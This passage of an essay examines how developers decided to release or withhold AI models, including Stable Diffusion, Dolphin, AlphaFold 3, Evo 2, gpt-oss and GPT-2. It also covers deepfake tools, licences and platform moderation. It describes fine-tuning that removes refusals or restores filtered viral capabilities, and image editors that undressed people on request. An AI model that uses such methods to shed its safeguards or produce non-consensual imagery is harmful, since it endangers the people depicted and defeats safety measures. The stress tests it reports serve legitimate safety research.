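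Mostaque later gave another reason in an interview that The Singju Post transcribed. He said OpenAI had shut out Ukrainians and Ukrainian content for six months in 2022, and "so we built an image generator" that anyone could download. The complaint has some basis, since Olson mentioned at the time that DALL-E 2 refused politically sensitive subjects such as Ukraine. But Mostaque gave more general reasons in her column, and the one about Ukraine sounds better with hindsight.

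Anna Eshoo, a Democratic congresswoman, cited reports that Stability AI had released an unsafe model to help it raise money, in a letter to the White House archived by Vote Smart. The company raised $101 million that autumn, and Mostaque had told Olson that he would charge for special access and for licences to generate famous characters. So he expected to profit from openness, though he might have released the model even without that prospect.

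Eshoo had stronger evidence on misuse. Users had posted generated pictures of violently beaten Asian women, and 4chan users were sharing generated pornography, some of it of real people. She quoted Mostaque telling users to make offensive images on their own machines once the model was released. She asked the White House to consider export controls, the same kind of power the State Department had used against Bernstein. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Moral Panic Over Open-Source Generative AI* (2022) defended the release. Casper, Christoffersen and Yew blamed both Stability AI and OpenAI, arguing that the misuse had been foreseeable.

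Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0 barely three months after the original. The images were better, but users could no longer make sexual images or imitate particular artists. *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology is like a sprint* (Meyer, 2022) reports that these choices caused controversy. According to a profile in Mercury, some users wondered whether the company had become like the gatekeepers it criticised.

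Stability AI also became less eager to be called the publisher of Stable Diffusion. In 2022 it had expressed "our pleasure" at the release, but in a submission from about early 2024 it said that a research team at LMU Munich had released version 1.0 and another company, Runway, had released version 1.5. This may be accurate, since several organisations built the model together, but it also means that no single organisation clearly made the decision to release it.

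### Dolphin and the freedom to use a model for anything

Eric Hartford makes a purer argument for freedom of use than EleutherAI, Kilcher or Mostaque did. He removes refusals from training data, fine-tunes other developers' open models on it, and publishes the results as Dolphin. In his 2023 essay *Uncensored Models*, he wrote that people from different cultures deserve models that suit them, that refusals get in the way of legitimate work such as writing fiction about evil characters, and that a program running on his computer should do what he asks.

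Hartford released Dolphin 3.0 in January 2025. According to its documentation, the model belongs to its users, who are responsible for what they do with it, just as they would be with a knife or a car. Hartford could have kept some refusals, such as those about weapons, but he preferred to let each user or business decide what the model should refuse.

This is close to Stallman's view, except that one version of Dolphin 3.0 came with restrictions. Hartford built it on Meta's Llama, so users got a model without refusals under Meta's licence, which forbids certain uses. People run Dolphin privately, so Hartford can't know what most of them use it for.

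### The molecule-design study

Fabio Urbina and his colleagues worked for a small American company that uses AI to look for medicines. A Swiss government laboratory invited them to a conference on how new technology might affect chemical and biological weapons. To prepare, they had their software search for toxic molecules instead of safe ones. In a few hours it produced thousands of candidates, including known chemical weapons and new molecules that it predicted would be at least as poisonous.

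*Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (2022) describes its experiment in general terms and leaves out the molecules, none of which the researchers made. They chose to warn people without giving the details, rather than say nothing or publish everything. They explained at the time that they wanted to alert colleagues who, like them, had hardly thought about misuse. They also suggested that developers could offer such models through an API.

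Urbina and his colleagues knew that even publishing a warning was risky, and wrote that they could erase the molecules but not the knowledge of how to recreate them. Their warning has since become a standard example in arguments about AI and weapons, so it reached the people they wanted to alert, but nobody can tell whether it also reached someone who wanted to copy the experiment.

### AlphaFold 3

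Google DeepMind published the code of AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and biologists built many other tools on it. AlphaFold 3 also predicts how proteins interact with DNA, RNA and potential drugs. In the company's tests, its predictions for small molecules such as drugs were accurate in 76% of cases, compared with 52% for the best earlier software (Kahn, 2024, *Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs reveal AI able to predict large swathes*).

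DeepMind published neither code nor weights when the AlphaFold 3 paper appeared in *Nature* on 8 May 2024. Researchers could use the model through a website for non-commercial work, with a limit of ten predictions a day and restrictions on which molecules they could test. The paper also included pseudocode, an outline of the program that a computer cannot run.

DeepMind gave a commercial reason for this. Its sister company, Isomorphic Labs, was using AlphaFold 3 to develop drugs and had deals with Eli Lilly and Novartis. According to Undark (2024), a DeepMind representative told *Nature*'s news team that the company had to "strike a balance" between wide access and its commercial interests.

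Magdalena Skipper, *Nature*'s editor-in-chief, defended the decision in Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024) and listed "potential implications for biosecurity" among the factors the journal considers. But the essayist in Undark found no statement in which DeepMind gave biosecurity as its reason for limiting access. The company had consulted more than 50 experts and told Kahn that the benefits far outweighed any added risk of bioweapons. That argument supports letting people use the model, and it makes it doubtful that DeepMind kept the code secret because of the danger.

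Ten scientists, including Wankowicz and Beltrao, quickly protested in *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility* that other researchers could not check the AlphaFold3 paper's claims. One of them, Roland Dunbrack, had reviewed the paper for *Nature* and repeatedly asked for the code without getting it. The group estimated that turning the pseudocode into a working program would take months. They also objected that the website did not let users test new drug-like molecules, although predicting how these behave was one of the paper's central claims.

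Some readers of Retraction Watch were less sympathetic. One pointed out that DeepMind could have kept everything secret or charged for each prediction. The scientists accepted the company's right to make money, but thought that in that case it should have announced the model on its own website rather than in a scientific journal.

DeepMind promised to release AlphaFold3 for academic use within six months, after more than 500 people had signed a petition. The total later passed 1,000, according to GEN's *AlphaFold 3 Angst*. By June other researchers were trying to build open versions, according to Callaway's *Who will make AlphaFold3 open source?* (2024). In November DeepMind published the code for non-commercial use. It gave the weights only to academics who asked for them, according to Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*, which reprints part of *Nature*'s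 report. If DeepMind had considered the code a weapons risk, a petition would hardly have changed its mind. Vetting people who want the weights could serve either safety or profit.

### Evo 2

The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, released Evo 2 in February 2025 with partners including Nvidia. Evo 2 does for DNA roughly what a language model does for text, and its developers trained it on about 9.3 trillion letters of genetic code from every domain of life. The methods that help researchers understand a harmless genome might also help someone design a dangerous virus.

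The Evo 2 team published almost everything about its genome model in early 2025, including the weights, training code and data. The team had first removed from the training data the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, and gave biosecurity as the reason at the time. Its tests confirmed that the model was poor at predicting how these viruses behave. The model still learned from the genomes of viruses that infect bacteria. Later in 2025, researchers used models from the Evo family to design working viruses of that kind, which might one day treat infections that antibiotics cannot.

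Filtering Evo 2's training data gave less protection once the model was released, because users could then fine-tune it. In *Open-Weight Genome Language Model Safeguards* (2025), James Black and colleagues fine-tuned the model on viruses that infect humans and recovered part of the missing ability. On one task relevant to misuse, the fine-tuned model did only slightly better than chance, so the filtering still gave some protection.

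### OpenAI's gpt-oss

In July 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the release of the company's first open-weight language models since GPT-2. He wanted more safety tests because OpenAI could not take the weights back once it had released them, he said. The company had already filtered some material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of the training data.

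OpenAI's researchers then tried to make the open-weight model as dangerous as they could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace and colleagues, 2025) describes how they trained away its refusals and trained it further on hacking and, with access to a web browser, on biology. Seger and colleagues had asked for this test two years earlier. The altered model did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" level of danger. It was slightly more capable in biology than other developers' open models but did not greatly advance what people could already download.

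OpenAI released gpt-oss in August under a standard open-source licence with no restrictions on use. It said the results had contributed to its decision. It also said open models would help organisations that could not afford closed ones and would spread AI built on democratic values. Commercial competition from popular Chinese open models probably also influenced the decision, though this is an inference.

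The test calls for some caution because OpenAI ran it on its own model, although it consulted outside experts. The comparison with other open models also lets the standard drift, because if every developer may add a little to what is already available, each release raises the baseline for the next one.

### Comparing the decisions

| Case | Decision | Reason stated at the time | Later reason or inferred motive | What followed |
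|---|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI, 2021–22 | Full release of weights | Safety research needs access; withholding is futile | Later: secrecy stifled innovation (Biderman) | Research by outsiders; GPT-4chan |
| GPT-4chan, 2022 | Full release of weights, without the bot code | Research; a prank; no added harm | Inferred: provocation (The Gradient) | Over 1,400 downloads, then removal; copies survive |
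| Stable Diffusion, 2022 | Weights with a use-restricted licence and a removable filter | No control by a few companies; fakes were coming anyway | Later: OpenAI's exclusion of Ukraine. Inferred: fundraising (Eshoo) | Pornography and fakes; a stricter version 2.0 |
| Dolphin 3.0, 2025 | Weights without refusals | The model belongs to its user, who answers for its use | None documented here | Private use that nobody can monitor |
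| Molecule design, 2022 | Paper published, molecules withheld | To warn colleagues without helping attackers | None documented here | A standard example in AI policy |
| AlphaFold 3, 2024 | Website only, then code, and weights for academics | Access balanced against commercial interests | Biosecurity, suggested by *Nature*'s editor | Protest and reversal within six months |
| Evo 2, 2025 | Full release, with some viral data left out | Biosecurity | None documented here | Others partly restored the missing ability |
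| gpt-oss, 2025 | Tests, then full release of weights | Little added risk; wider access | Inferred: competition with Chinese models | Open weights with no restrictions on use |

Developers have cited safety as a reason both to release models and to withhold them. EleutherAI released models so that people could study their dangers, while the most restrictive decision about a scientific tool, AlphaFold 3, had a commercial explanation. Commercial motives also led to both choices. Stability AI expected to make money by giving its model weights away, while DeepMind expected to make money by keeping its own.

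### Whether effective accelerationism influenced these releases

There is little evidence that e/acc led to the open releases. EleutherAI published its reasons in 2021, before Jezos launched the movement in May 2022. Kilcher released GPT-4chan a few weeks after the launch, but he had started working on it about three months before its release.

Mostaque defended the release of Stable Diffusion, which came out a month after the *Notes*, on grounds of access and free expression, never thermodynamics or growth. His claim that chaos "was coming anyway" sounds accelerationist, but people had called technology inevitable long before e/acc existed. He and Leahy both signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models. That spring Mostaque also warned, in the BBC's *AI creator on the risks, opportunities and how it may make humans*, that in the worst case AI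 "basically controls humanity".

The later cases are no better documented. Hartford's argument for Dolphin concerns users' rights and does not depend on AI continuing to improve. Özcan and colleagues argue that developers should not base release decisions on "ideology, precedent, or commercial pressure", but the aims they attribute to developers of popular open models are low cost, artificial general intelligence and wide access. Even if some of those developers share e/acc's outlook, that would not show that it changed what they released.

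The release most clearly linked to e/acc is the simulation software from Verdon's company, Extropic. But a company without that philosophy would also have had good reason to give away a tool for trying out its hardware, and the software has far less potential for serious harm than a model such as Evo 2.

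## Whether a publisher is responsible for what users do

Eric Hartford tells people who download Dolphin that they are responsible for what they do with it. Many open-source developers think the same about their own programs. *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source* (Widder, Nafus and colleagues, 2022) gives the most detailed account of how such developers reason, based on interviews with eleven people who developed, tested, moderated or used one open-source program for making deepfakes.

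### A deepfake project with rules against pornography

The program began as face-swapping code that an anonymous user posted on Reddit. The project's first leader copied the code to GitHub, a site for sharing and developing software, and later leaders rewrote it. They released it under the GNU General Public License (GPL), which guarantees Freedom 0 and requires anyone who distributes a modified version to do so under the same terms.

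The leaders publicly opposed abuse. On their project page, they recommended the program for art, political commentary and learning about AI, and refused to support anything illegal, unethical or made without consent. Users were immediately banned for even discussing sexual content in the project's chat server and forum, which often had more than 500 users online at once. One leader had no objection to pornography in general but didn't want to investigate each request. He said the face might belong to the user's willing wife or to a neighbour's 12-year-old daughter.

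The project's leaders also had a reputation to protect. After the press linked the project to pornography made without consent, Google dropped the project from search results, GitHub required users to log in to see it, and Discord banned some of its members. GitHub lifted the login requirement on condition that the project adopt a code of conduct. The leaders thought this treatment unfair, because a rival project linked directly to a pornography site and apparently faced no such restrictions.

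The leaders knew that a user who kept quiet would escape a ban. One of them sometimes learned from automatic crash reports that people were making pornography with the program. He needed the reports to fix bugs, so he tried not to read those details. He admitted that someone could argue for banning these users.

### Why members thought they could do no more

Members treated Freedom 0 as something they could not change. A leader said that nobody could restrict the program "and we can't do anything about that", although he had helped to choose the licence. By the time of the interviews, changing the licence would have required the consent of many anonymous contributors. A moderator also thought closing the code would "kill the project", because volunteers would stop offering free help and ideas.

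Others said the program was only a tool. One compared the project to a company that makes paint and canvas, and asked whether anyone would blame Photoshop for a face pasted onto another person's body. Members also thought deepfakes were inevitable. One leader thought someone had probably used the program to try to influence an election, but said that whoever did it would otherwise have used a competitor's program.

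The leaders had discussed a filter to block pornography and a watermark to identify fakes, but decided against both. One leader argued that because anyone can edit open-source code, somebody would publish a copy without the filter, known as a fork, and users would move to it. The leader feared that the fork would have no ethical guidelines or moderators, so adding the filter would leave the project with less influence. Some members also felt that forcing restrictions on people would invade their computers.

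The argument about forks conflicts with the argument about inevitability. If programs that welcome pornographers already exist, one more fork adds little harm. Moderation also had little effect on the people the project would lose, since they already hid what they made. The leader's fear makes more sense for undecided users, who might behave better in a community that disapproves of abuse than in one that teaches it.

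One member disagreed with the leaders and thought a filter would stop many people, because those who want pornography seldom care how the program works and only "very good programmers" could remove the restriction. Widder took up this point in *Episode 4* of the Open Source Initiative's podcast, calling a filter a "speed bump" and arguing that preventing even 10% of abuse would matter to the women it spared. But one good programmer can remove the filter and publish the altered copy for everyone to use. The filter's usefulness therefore depends on how easily other people can find that copy, which sites such as GitHub partly control.

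### Harm from a program's construction and harm from its use

Widder and colleagues distinguish harm that comes from how developers build a system from harm that comes from how people use it. A face-recognition program that fails on dark skin is an example of the first, and its developers can fix it with better data. But people can use a face-swapping program to put a woman into pornography even when the program works perfectly, so fixing bugs won't prevent that harm. Widder and colleagues treat the two kinds of harm as ends of a continuum, since a system's design also affects what people are likely to do with it.

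Open source is a good safeguard against faulty or malicious code, because outsiders can read the code and trace each line to its author. One interviewee recalled a closed deepfake app whose maker had secretly added a program that mined cryptocurrency on customers' computers. Outsiders might have caught it if the code had been open. But the claim that openness makes software accountable is weaker for misuse, because publishing the code does not reveal what people do with it and saves an abuser the work of writing the program.

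The researchers chose the project because it was unusually willing to discuss ethics, and they recruited interviewees through a message that one of its leaders posted. All eleven interviewees were men, mostly from the United States and Europe, and people do not always behave as they say they do. The study warns against generalising to other open-source communities. It also says the project's rules were having "clear effects", but the evidence is what members said about the rules, and nobody counted abusive videos with and without them.

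### Testing the claim that tools are neutral

Tool neutrality is the claim that tools have no moral character and that only their users are responsible for harm. Ehmke calls this the "Tech is Just a Hammer" argument in *Four Reasons Not to Care About Ethics in Open Source*. But even if a hammer has no moral character, its seller can still do wrong. A shopkeeper who sells one to a man shouting that he will kill his neighbour shares the blame, though the man is no less guilty. A publisher's responsibility likewise depends on what the publisher did and knew.

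A publisher's design choices make some uses easier than others. In Widder's example, someone can throw a gun like a Frisbee or kill a person with a Frisbee, but each object makes its intended use much easier. A developer who adds a button labelled "undress", or trains a model on naked bodies to make the button work, has chosen which use to make easy. Someone who publishes a general-purpose programming language has made no comparable choice about pornography.

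A publisher is also more responsible for harm that a reasonable person would have foreseen. Widder and colleagues cite a 2019 study which found that 96% of deepfakes online were pornography made without consent, so anyone who has published a face-swapping program since then could have foreseen this use. Foreseeing harm creates a duty to take precautions whose benefits outweigh their drawbacks, but not necessarily a duty to stop publishing. Car makers know that drivers will kill people with their cars, and few people think they should stop making them, but they are expected to fit brakes and seat belts.

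Copyright law requires more than foresight for liability. GitHub welcomed a court ruling that a provider is liable for its customers' infringements only for "conscious, culpable conduct, not mere awareness". GitHub had argued for this standard and benefits from it. The standard makes sense for a company that carries everyone's traffic. But an unauthorised copy of a song does much less harm than a fake nude of a schoolgirl, and a person can behave badly without being legally liable.

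The share of uses that are harmful also matters, because it helps a publisher judge how much good would be lost by not publishing. Suppose, for illustration, that people make ten million pictures with a general image model, 1% of them abusive, and 10,000 with an undressing tool, 95% of them abusive. The general model is used to make 100,000 abusive pictures, more than ten times the undressing tool's 9,500. But withholding the general model would also prevent 9.9 million harmless pictures, while withholding the undressing tool would prevent only 500 harmless ones. A publisher can use the total amount of abuse, rather than the share, to decide how much effort to put into safeguards.

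Defenders of neutrality can still argue that the user chose freely. Lawyers have long accepted that a deliberate wrong by someone else can break the chain of causation. This is sensible, because otherwise a chemistry teacher would be responsible for every former pupil's wrongs. But the rule has exceptions. In the English case *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator left a client's house unlocked while he went to fetch wallpaper, and a thief stole from it. The court made the decorator pay for the stolen property because the purpose of locking the door was to keep thieves out.

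A filter against sexual images of real people has a similar purpose, so a publisher who leaves it out can't put all the blame on the user. The comparison is imperfect, because the decorator had agreed to look after the house, and a publisher has made no agreement with the women in users' photographs. But those women haven't agreed to have their photographs used this way, which is a reason to expect more care from the publisher.

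### A general image model and an undressing tool

DeepNude, released in 2019, turned a photograph of a clothed woman into a fake nude. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025) cites a study which found that the program could not do the same to men, because its developer had trained it specifically on images of women. The program had one purpose, its victims were foreseeable, and the user only had to supply a photograph, so it is not comparable to Photoshop.

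Stable Diffusion can draw a cathedral or a cartoon dog as easily as it can draw a person, so its publishers have a much stronger case that the user is responsible. But people still use it for abuse on a large scale. In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) identified 24,105 sexual fakes of real people on 4chan, which is not typical of the internet. Stable Diffusion models had produced 42.7% of the images, and Wan, an open video model from Alibaba, had produced 66.5% of the videos. Of the people depicted, 55.8% were not celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier research. Many of these victims probably knew the person who made the fakes.

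Most of this abuse relies on small files called LoRAs, which users add to a general model to make it produce a particular style or person. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) counted almost 35,000 downloadable variants of image models that imitate identifiable people. Users had downloaded them nearly 15 million times, and 96% of the variants targeted women. Someone who publishes a file for making nudes of one named actress is in much the same position as DeepNude's developer. The company that published the underlying model is less directly involved in the harm, but it chose the model's training data and safeguards.

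In *Unmoderated by Design*, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) of AI Forensics, a group that investigates technology platforms, tested how general image editors behave without such files. They asked the nine models behind the leading image-editing "Spaces" on Hugging Face, web pages where visitors can run a model without installing it, to make the person in an AI-generated photograph topless. Seven did so at the first request. The other two did not, which suggests that a publisher can release a popular editor that resists at least the simplest attempts at abuse.

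The researchers then put up their own image-editing Spaces, recorded what visitors asked for, and returned an error message every time. In a week they collected 1,081 different requests. An AI model classified 73% of them as sexual, and the researchers checked part of its work by hand. Of the sexual requests, 83% were to undress or sexualise the person in the picture, or about 61% of all requests. Roughly 50 requests targeted children.

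Bouchaud and Semenzin consider 73% a lower bound because they had not advertised their pages as sexual. That may be true of similar Spaces, but the figure is a poor guide to image models in general. Commercial editors often refuse to make fake nudes, so people who want them have a reason to use free pages without filters, while a designer may run the same model at home and never visit such a page. The researchers also could not tell how many of the pictures showed real people. Even so, anyone who now puts up a free image editor without a filter should expect many visitors to use it for abuse.

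A developer of a general model is not to blame for every fake that users make with it, but should take precautions that leave most legitimate uses intact. Stability AI did something like this when it released Stable Diffusion 2.0, which could no longer make sexual images. DeepNude's developer could not do the same, because undressing women was the app's only function.

### Licences that forbid some uses

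Use-restricted licences are meant as a compromise between Freedom 0 and secrecy. Coraline Ada Ehmke wrote the best-known example for ordinary software, the Hippocratic License, in 2019. It forbids uses that violate the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. A later version lets developers add clauses, for example against mass surveillance. Ehmke helps lead the Ethical Source movement, which wants developers to have a say in how others use their work.

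Responsible AI Licenses, or RAIL, apply the same idea to models. BigScience used one for BLOOM, and the original Stable Diffusion came with another. Users may share and modify the model, but they must pass on the licence's list of forbidden uses to the next recipient. Stable Diffusion's list includes harassing people and exploiting children. Meta wrote its own terms for Llama, with a use policy that forbids uses including violence, child exploitation and military applications. Meta may end the licence of anyone who breaks the terms, who must then delete the model.

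These licences have spread further among AI models than in ordinary software. Daniel McDuff and colleagues estimated that about 40,000 software and model repositories had adopted one by the end of 2023. Many of these repositories probably held altered versions of Stable Diffusion or Llama, which had to keep the original terms, so the figure is weak evidence of how many developers chose restrictions. Ethical licences for ordinary software face more resistance. Widder and colleagues note that GitHub's guide to choosing a licence points only to licences that protect Freedom 0, and warns that "businesses and savvy developers won't touch" a project without one. Some leading AI developers have also avoided restrictions, including OpenAI with gpt-oss and Alibaba with Wan.

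There is much less evidence that developers enforce their licences. No developer appears to have won a court case against someone for using a model in a forbidden way. A developer who sued might first have to establish that copyright covers model weights, since a computer produced them. The 4chan study also gives little reason to think that licence terms deter anonymous abusers. Stable Diffusion's licence forbids harassment and Wan's forbids nothing, yet each model dominated a category of sexual fakes. The comparison is crude, because users also choose models for quality, but it shows no obvious benefit from forbidding harassment.

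Llama's terms banned military use, but Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military tool on an early Llama model. Meta said the use was unauthorised and broke its policy, but it had no way to take the weights back. Within days it relaxed the ban, announcing that American agencies and contractors could use Llama for national security work. Stallman would presumably see Meta's choice of which military may use Llama as an example of the power he does not want authors to have.

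The Open Source Initiative does not accept licences like these as open source, because clause 6 of its definition forbids restricting the field of use. It is right about the definition, but that does not show that a restriction is unwise. The more serious objection is that bad actors will ignore the terms. In Widder's Stack Overflow article, Ehmke answers that misuse by companies may be the more pressing concern, and that companies and their lawyers "care very much about what a license says". She accepts that a project may lose users, since she would judge it by its effect on people's lives rather than by how many large companies adopt it.

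Widder compares the licences to computer security, where no measure stops every attack but many make attacks slower or more expensive. A community can also use a licence to tell users what it considers acceptable, as the deepfake project did with its public statement. A licence also gives sites that host models a reason to remove copies that break its terms. Gorwa and Veale treat licensing as one way such sites moderate models.

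The reply is convincing about companies that want to stay within the law. It is less convincing about removal, because a hosting site can write and enforce its own rules whatever the licence says. For example, the deepfake project's GPL licence permitted every use, but GitHub still got the project to adopt a code of conduct by restricting access to its page.

### What GitHub and Hugging Face have done

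GitHub removed copies of DeepNude in July 2019 under its rule against obscene content, according to Slashdot's *GitHub Removed Open Source Versions of 'Deepfakes' Porn App DeepNude* (2019). The Daily Dot reported that the program kept spreading elsewhere.

GitHub's *A policy proposal on our approach to deepfake tools and responsible AI* (April 2024) compares deepfake tools to malware. Security researchers learn from code that exploits flaws, so GitHub allows it for research but bans projects that support active attacks. It proposed a similar rule for deepfake code, which would ban projects that are designed for, or encourage, disinformation or non-consensual intimate imagery.

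Users argued about the proposal in GitHub's *Add Policy on Synthetic and Manipulated Media Tools*. One asked whether the site would also ban kitchen knives. Another asked why it tolerated tools for cheating at games, which also do only harm. GitHub's staff said the rule would not affect general tools such as Stable Diffusion, or research into removing a model's refusals. A user replied that exempting Stable Diffusion would make the rule largely ineffective, because people commonly use the tool to make deepfakes. The 4chan figures suggest that the user had a point, though banning Stable Diffusion would have punished far more people than it stopped from making deepfakes.

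The rule soon affected DeepFaceLab, a popular face-swapping program. Its developer wrote that GitHub would delete the project in three days unless he removed links to MrDeepFakes, a site for sexual deepfakes. He protested that the links led only to the site's forum, and said he would offer a new face-swapping method only to "VIP customers". GitHub answered that it wanted the research to stay public and asked for a few changes.

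The National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a campaign group, claimed in *VICTORY! Microsoft’s GitHub Takes Concrete Steps to Combat Image-Based Sexual Abuse* that GitHub had removed DeepFaceLab. But Ars Technica (2025) later reported, in May, that the project had been frozen since the previous November and that anyone could still copy it. The campaigners had an interest in announcing a victory, and the later report is more specific.

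GitHub moved the rule into a separate policy in October 2025, a month after jessephus (2025), a member of its staff, proposed the change. The current policy also covers language models, and bans projects meant for making sexual images of children or violent extremist propaganda. To decide what a project is meant for, the company looks at how its makers have configured it, how they advertise it, which sites they link to and what help they give users. Publishers control most of these choices, so the policy holds them responsible for their own conduct without blaming them for everything their users do. Its weakness is that a developer can delete a few links and an explicit description while leaving the code unchanged.

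Hugging Face has still not fully enforced its ban on nonconsensual sexual content. In June 2026, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reported that one user had uploaded more than a dozen LoRAs for making fake nudes of political figures. The company had removed some similar files after earlier investigations. Transformer also notes that Britain had passed an explicit ban on distributing such tools but had not yet brought it into force, and that the United States had no such ban in force.

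The US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) wrote to Hugging Face's chief executive in July about Bouchaud and Semenzin's review of nearly 500 Spaces, in which only 3% showed signs of checking what the model produced and none checked what users typed or uploaded. The members of the deepfake project had a fair excuse for having no filter, since their program ran on other people's computers, where users could delete it. Hugging Face runs Spaces on its own machines, where visitors cannot delete one. The EU's ban on undressing apps, which applies from 2 December 2026, covers AI systems that lack reasonable safeguards as well as those designed for abuse.

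## Whether withholding code makes a difference

The deepfake developers, Mostaque and EleutherAI all thought that much of the misuse would happen whatever they did. If someone else is about to publish equivalent code, withholding it prevents little harm and deprives honest users of it.

Whether withholding code makes a difference depends on counterfactual availability, or whether and when others could get the same capability if the publisher held it back. Most capabilities become available eventually, but a two-year delay may leave enough time to build a defence, which a two-week delay probably wouldn't.

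### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, and the model could write unusually coherent paragraphs. OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would withhold the trained model for fear of malicious use. It published a version with 117 million parameters and withheld three larger ones, the largest with 1.5 billion, while it studied the risks.

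Shevlane's *Artefacts of Intelligence* draws on interviews with many of the people involved in the release of GPT-2. A senior OpenAI employee told him he realised how good the model had become while sitting in an airport, using it to generate fake news about Theresa May and Brexit. The employee also wanted to change how researchers publish before anyone built something more dangerous. OpenAI knew others could copy GPT-2, but expected its release policy to limit how many did so at first. Critics expected copies almost immediately. One professor said a single person with enough computing power could reproduce the results within a month or two.

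In late May, researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI published Grover, a similar model designed to write fake news. The project had taken less than two months. People in their tests found its propaganda more trustworthy than propaganda written by humans. The team withheld the largest version from the public but sent it to researchers who asked by email, and the lead author told Shevlane that he checked applicants by Googling their names. He thought OpenAI's secrecy was dangerous because nobody could build defences against a model they couldn't study. His team had also published programs for detecting machine-written news.

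In June, Connor Leahy, then an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had reproduced the largest version of GPT-2. He planned to release it on 1 July unless someone persuaded him not to. The work had taken him about 200 hours, using free computing from Google that he valued at around $43,000. Jack Clark, OpenAI's head of policy, talked to him about possible misuse but did not change his mind.

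Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to build advanced AI safely, then made a different argument. He thought GPT-2 would do little harm, but wanted researchers to get used to respecting each other's caution before someone built a dangerous model. Leahy agreed at once and kept his copy private.

Leahy's decision to withhold his copy of GPT-2 made no practical difference to misuse, because the copy was weaker than the small model OpenAI had already released, as *The Hacker Learns to Trust* acknowledges. He became only somewhat more cautious about publishing. He said he still stood by most of his original arguments for it, and a year later he helped to start EleutherAI, which publishes its language models.

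Gokaslan and Cohen, two graduate students at Brown University, released a full-sized copy of GPT-2 in August. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues pointed out that OpenAI's strategy relied on the model being hard to replicate. The students had used $500,000 worth of free computing from Google, mostly on experiments that turned out to be unnecessary. Gokaslan told Shevlane that a patient person could have made the copy for less than $10,000, and that Google had helped because it wanted to show off its own AI chips.

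In September the software company Salesforce released CTRL, a slightly larger model that could write in a chosen style, such as that of a Reddit forum about conspiracy theories. OpenAI published the largest GPT-2 in November. It said it had kept to its original plan in order to give other developers a complete test case, but the senior employee admitted to Shevlane that the copies had contributed to the decision.

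Shevlane judges the staged release a partial success. He estimates that a malicious person had to wait four to seven months to download a comparable model, longer than the critics predicted. Several organisations that could have published sooner chose to wait. The Israeli company AI21 followed OpenAI's schedule even though it thought the danger exaggerated, and Nvidia published the code for a model five times as large but withheld the weights. However, restraint by most groups could not prevent a release once a few disagreed.

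The delay may also have prevented very little harm. According to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, OpenAI's August report found no malicious uses of the released versions, and the company knew of five other groups that had replicated the full model. By November, Shevlane writes, OpenAI had found that the feared machine-written disinformation had not yet appeared on public platforms. Its absence is weak evidence that withholding worked, since anyone could have downloaded a full-sized copy since August. It is better evidence that OpenAI overestimated the danger, although people who post machine-written propaganda have good reason to hide it.

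In the long run the critics were right about availability. In *GPT-2 five years later*, Willison (2024) puts the cost of training a comparable model from scratch at about $20. He also quotes Clark, who, looking back on the decision, compared predicting AI risks to trading shares, where a person can be right about what will happen but wrong about when.

Withholding code can delay misuse only if the code provides a dangerous capability that is not yet available elsewhere. Shevlane notes that people could use GPT-2 to help with surveillance by classifying large amounts of text. Withholding it for that reason would have achieved almost nothing, because BERT, a public model, was already about as good at such tasks.

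### How far open models trail closed ones

The lag between closed and open models gives a rough idea of how much time a leading developer gains by keeping its weights private. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that this lag averaged four months. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score. For each day from January to late May, it compared the best open-weight model with earlier models and found the most recent date when the best model of any kind was not clearly better.

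Epoch's test is fairly generous to open models. To allow for uncertainty, Epoch recalculates the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counts an open model as level with a closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of these recalculations. If the open model had to score higher outright, the lag would be six months.

Epoch adds that the true gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder to improve results on public ones, and some companies don't release their most capable models. *How far behind are open models* finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, points out that Epoch runs coding tests with very simple software, and that models might perform differently with the coding tools they trained on.

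The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) studied hacking separately, since a model can be strong in one field and weak in another. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) used 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website, and gave each model five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from February, so it was four months behind.

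AISI also built simulated company networks for the models to attack. One attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI has less confidence in this result because it used only a few networks, none of them actively defended. Combining both kinds of test, AISI estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

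CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, also found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from February on hacking, but only one from December on overall ability. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open model six to seven months behind on hacking. The lag depends on what the testers measure, but none of these estimates is close to zero or as long as a year.

If a leading company had published its weights on launch day, everyone would have had its model's abilities several months sooner. A company whose model is no better than the best open one has much less to gain by withholding it. The inevitability argument is therefore much stronger for a developer behind the leaders than for one in the lead.

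But a lag measured on past models may not hold for future ones. AISI warns that it can't predict from its estimate whether open models will match the large jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April. AISI and CAISI later tested Kimi K3, a newer Chinese open model. It did better than GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on hacking, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

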